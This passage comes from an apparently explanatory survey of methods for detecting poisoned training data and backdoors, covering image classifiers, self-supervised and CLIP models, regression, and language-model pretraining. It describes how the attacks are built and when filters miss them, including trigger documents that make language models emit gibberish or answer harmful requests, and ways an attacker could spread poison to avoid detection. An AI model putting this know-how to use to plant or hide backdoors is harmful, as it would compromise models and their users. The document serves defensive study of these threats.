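This requires a shift of about 3.2D from the overall clean mean, more than three times the distance between two classes. Nothing obvious in ordinary training would make a network place poisoned samples that far out.

In this example the class differences take up only nine directions, so the poison might still appear in the tenth. This fits Le and colleagues' code experiments, where the filter did much better with ten components than with three when 1% of the data was poisoned. Function summaries don't fall into classes, so the filter had to work on the whole training set. The test was fairly easy in one respect, because the poisoned samples shared a false summary that probably gave them a strong common signal. *A Survey of Trojans in Neural Models of Source Code* (2023) reports that spectral signatures worked on code when the poison differed clearly from the rest of the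 training data, and less well when it was stealthier.

### Self-supervised learning

Self-supervised learning trains a network on unlabelled data, using a task such as recognising that two altered copies of a photograph came from the same original. The developer then trains a small classifier on top of this network with a modest labelled set. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning only the unlabelled images.

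*ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested whether existing filters could find such poison in CIFAR-10, after replacing the label-trained representations with self-supervised ones and processing all the images together. Two of the three attacks put a checkerboard or a coloured square on half the images in one category, or 5% of the dataset. Some of the paper's tables print 0.5%, but 5% matches the reported false positive rates. The third attack, CTRL, added a faint frequency pattern to 1% of the dataset. The table gives true and false positive rates in percent.

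| Filter | Checkerboard, TPR / FPR | Coloured square, TPR / FPR | CTRL, TPR / FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 0.08 / 7.89 | 0.44 / 7.87 | 1.20 / 1.50 |
| SPECTRE | 0.64 / 7.86 | 2.36 / 7.77 | 0.40 / 1.51 |
| Activation clustering | 6.72 / 28.6 | 9.88 / 28.4 | 36.8 / 21.3 |
| ASSET | 91.5 / 0.67 | 96.0 / 0.25 | 97.4 / 0.69 |

Spectral signatures did far worse than chance on the checkerboard. The method removed 7.5% of the images but caught only two of the 2,500 poisoned ones, while removing the same number at random would have caught about 188. A possible explanation is that the leading component separated other categories from each other. The images at its extremes would then have come from those categories, and the poisoned images, which were all in one category, would have had low scores.

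The checkerboard and the square are poor tests, though, because neither attack worked well. With either one, the final classifier assigned roughly 9% or 10% of triggered images to the target class, compared with under 2% without an attack, so the network had learned little that a filter could find. CTRL succeeded 81.4% of the time without filtering and 81.3% with spectral signatures. Activation clustering reduced the rate to 36.5%, but it discarded so many clean images that accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.6%.

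These results do not show how much of the failure comes from pooling, because removing the labels changed both the representations and the grouping, and Pan and colleagues did not test the two changes separately. They could have sorted the self-supervised representations by CIFAR-10's known categories, which would have raised the poison share for CTRL from 1% to about 10% of the examined group. If PCA had then found the poison, the grouping would have been the main problem.

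### How ASSET separates the poison

ASSET trains a detector network to treat clean and poisoned samples differently. It needs a small set of trusted clean images, 1,000 in these experiments, but they can be unlabelled. The detector has k outputs, f₁ to f_k, and the method measures how unequal they are for a given image by their variance:

L = (1/k) Σᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)²

where f̄ is the average output. Training repeats three steps:

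1. Take a batch of trusted images and adjust the detector to make L smaller for them.
2. Take a batch of suspect images and use a small second network to pick out those that look least like the trusted ones.
3. Adjust the detector to make L larger for the images picked out in step 2.

Clean images in the suspect set resemble the trusted ones, so the first and third steps roughly cancel for them. No trusted image contains the trigger, so L rises for poisoned images. The second step matters most when few images are poisoned, since nearly every image in a random batch is then clean.

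To choose a cut-off, the method sets aside the half of the dataset with the highest values of L, fits a Gaussian to the rest, and flags every image that is very unlikely under that Gaussian. The defender must assume that less than half of the data is poisoned, but doesn't have to guess the share. ASSET caught more than 90% of the poison with each of four self-supervised training methods. It did about as well when the detector had 5, 100 or 1,000 outputs instead of 10, so the defender doesn't need to know how many categories the data contain.

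### Fine-tuning a pre-trained network

Pan and colleagues took networks already trained on other data and fine-tuned them on poisoned CIFAR-10 images in four attacks. The images had class labels, but the networks' representations came largely from the earlier training. On average, spectral signatures caught 47% of the poison, activation clustering 30%, SPECTRE 70% and ASSET 97%.

Spectral signatures did worst against an attack that blended a second picture into 20% of the images, when only the network's last layer was fine-tuned. The filter caught 11.6% of the poison and flagged 34.6% of the clean images. Those rates imply that it removed 30% of the data, so removing the same number of images at random would have caught more than twice as much poison.

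Fine-tuning only the last layer may explain part of this. The representations that PCA examines stay as they were before the network saw the trigger, so training can't amplify the trigger's effect on them. The poisoned examples still differed detectably from the clean ones, because SPECTRE caught 68.5% of them. The difference may lie in a direction of low variance, which whitening can amplify.

### Regression: predicting a number instead of a class

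Some datasets have a correct answer for each example but no classes. In *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested their detector, Telltale, on a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. They put a white square in the corner of about 41 of the 4,113 training images (1%) and changed the recorded age for each to 50. The backdoor worked every time, and Telltale caught all the poisoned images with a false positive rate of 0.04%, or about two clean photographs.

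Telltale records each sample's training error after every pass through the data and keeps only the part of this record from after the network has settled. A second network compresses the record, and a Fourier transform then separates it into fluctuations of different frequencies. This is the paper's "spectrum", which is unrelated to eigenvalues. A clustering method called DBSCAN flags the samples that lie outside the main group.

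DBSCAN does not require a preset number of clusters. When Gao and colleagues replaced it with k-means set to two clusters, the detector flagged 51% of an unpoisoned dataset. They also ran ASSET on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, and it flagged 37% of the images, compared with 1.2% for Telltale. False alarms on this scale would be a serious problem for anyone screening many datasets, most of which are presumably clean.

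Telltale needs the recorded ages because it can't calculate the training error without them. PCA could run on the age network's internal activations without using the ages directly. But poison would make up 1% of the whole set, and a network trained to estimate age probably represents age as one of the strongest sources of variation. Gao and colleagues did not test this.

### Image and caption pairs

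CLIP, a widely used method for training on web data, trains one network on images and another on their captions so that each image and its caption receive similar representations. The trained networks can then classify an image without further training by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a banana".

In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) poisoned CC3M, a public collection of captioned web images, 2.3 million of which they could still download. They added a small black-and-white patch to 0.01% of the images, about 230, and gave them captions that mentioned a banana. The attack success rate was 100%.

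They did not test spectral signatures, but a rough calculation suggests that the method would have trouble detecting the poison. CLIP compares representations by direction, so they can be scaled to a length of 1, which puts the clean and poisoned means at most 2 apart. At a poison share of 0.01%, the difference between the means adds a variance of at most 0.0004. Suppose the clean representations have a total variance of 0.5, spread evenly over the network's 1,024 dimensions. Each direction would then have a variance of about 0.0005, already more than the poison could add. Real images vary much more in some directions than in others, so the leading component would have a far larger variance.

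The detectors that worked look at each sample's immediate surroundings instead. They take a random batch of 2,048 images and measure the distance from each image to its 16th nearest neighbour, written k-dist with k = 16. One of them, the simplified local outlier factor, compares this distance for an image q with the same distance for its neighbours o:

SLOF(q) = (1/k) Σₒ k-dist(q) / k-dist(o)

A score well above 1 means that q has more empty space around it than its neighbours do. Poisoned images lie together, far from the clean ones. When they make up 0.01% of the data, a batch contains 0.2 of them on average, so a poisoned image in the batch usually has only distant clean neighbours. Poisoned images are therefore more isolated within a batch when they are rare, even though their rarity weakens the variance signal.

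With a ResNet-50 image network, a randomly chosen poisoned image scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one at least 97% of the time in every attack, and 99.86% of the time for the patch attack. At web scale, even the patch result would leave a poisoned image ranked, on average, below about 0.14% of the clean images, or 3,200, when there are only about 230 poisoned images to find. Detection was weaker with a vision transformer, where the figure for a clean-label attack was 71%.

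Huang and colleagues therefore removed the top 10% of the data and retrained. Attack success fell below 1% for seven of the nine attacks and to 9.6% and 15% for the other two. Accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. Scoring the images took 15 minutes on four A100 graphics processors, not counting the time to train the model that produced the representations.

### Using the caption as a clue

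A caption can partly replace a class label, because an attacker who changes it may create a mismatch with the picture. PCA on the images alone does not use this mismatch. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a detector called CASCADE, which was tested on CC3M with 0.5% of the pairs poisoned.

CASCADE uses existing models to generate a text representation from each image. It compares how well the generated text and the actual caption match the image, and treats the image-caption pairs with the largest gap as probably poisoned. It then flags uncertain pairs whose captions closely resemble those of the probably poisoned pairs, since poisoned captions tend to name the same object in similar phrases.

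Across nine attacks, the detector could catch every poisoned pair with an average false positive rate of 5.79%, which means wrongly flagging about 58,000 of every million clean pairs. Finding the cut-off that catches every poisoned pair requires knowing which pairs are poisoned, so a defender couldn't count on the same result.

The method also depends on its first group containing poison. In an unpoisoned collection, the worst mismatches would be ordinary errors, and the second stage could flag good captions that resemble those errors. A clean-label attack might avoid detection in the first stage by putting the trigger only on pictures whose captions already name the target.

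### Poison in the training text of language models

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than the percentage of training text the attacker controls, which is how researchers used to describe attacks on language models. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

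The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100 documents. The main experiments covered 72 models, counting three training runs for each combination of settings.

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an existing chat model, to answer harmful requests after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later safety training that commercial models receive. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

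If the number of poisoned documents stays constant, the signal available to a variance-based filter shrinks as the corpus grows. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. The table shows how large the mean shift would have to be in two idealised cases if a defender split each corpus into pieces as long as the average poisoned document, about 1,680 tokens, and gave each piece a 4,096-dimensional representation. The earlier CIFAR-10 example is included for comparison.

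| Data, with 250 poisoned samples | Samples | Poison share of the data | Shift needed to outweigh one natural direction | Shift needed to exceed sampling noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One CIFAR-10 class | 5,250 | 4.8% | 4.7σ | 4.4σ |
| All of CIFAR-10 | 50,250 | 0.5% | 14σ | 7.6σ |
| Text for the smallest model | 7.1 million | 0.0035% | 169σ | 26σ |
| Text for the largest model | 155 million | 0.00016% | 787σ | 56σ |

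In the first case, clean data have variance σ² in one natural direction and almost none in the poison's direction. The required shift then grows with the square root of the corpus size, so a hundred times as much text requires ten times the shift. In the second case, clean data are Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every direction, and the only obstacle is error in the estimated covariance. A hundred times as much text then requires about three times the shift. Real text has many strong natural directions, such as language and subject, so the first case probably describes it better.

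A defender could try to recover some of the signal by grouping the text by website or topic, as other filters group images by class. This would help if the attacker's documents ended up in the same group, but an attacker could spread them across many sites. The gibberish documents would probably be easier to find with a language model, which assigns extremely low probability to random tokens. Poisoned examples written in normal prose, such as those in the fine-tuning attack, would not stand out in this way.

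PCA is more promising for fine-tuning sets because they are much smaller. In a set of 100,000 examples, 250 poisoned ones make up 0.25%, about 70 times their share of the smallest training corpus. But 0.25% is only a quarter of the lowest share that Le and colleagues tested on code.

### An apparent backdoor in a public dataset

There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. Tran, Hayase, Qi, Le, Pan and their colleagues all tested PCA on poison they had planted themselves, so their results can't show how it would perform against an unknown attacker. Huang and colleagues came closest to a real case when they also searched CC3M without poisoning it, but they used a local outlier detector similar to SLOF, not PCA.

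They ranked the images by outlier score and looked through the top of the list by hand. Some were placeholders reading "this image is no longer available", which still had the captions of the missing pictures. Others were nearly identical pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption about number-shaped candles. The cake appeared 798 times, about 0.03% of the collection and three times the share that was enough for the patch attack.

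To test whether models had learned the cake as a trigger, Huang and colleagues searched for a pattern that would make a model match any picture with the cake caption. They recovered one from their own model and another from a publicly released model trained on CC12M, a larger collection of captioned web images. When they added these patterns to unrelated ImageNet photographs, the models matched the photographs with the cake caption 92% and 99% of the time, respectively.

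Huang and colleagues describe the backdoor as unintentional, and repeated copies of a stock picture would be enough to explain it. The outlier scores could not have shown whether it was intentional, since they were also high for dead links. People had to look at the pictures to tell the backdoor images from the dead links.
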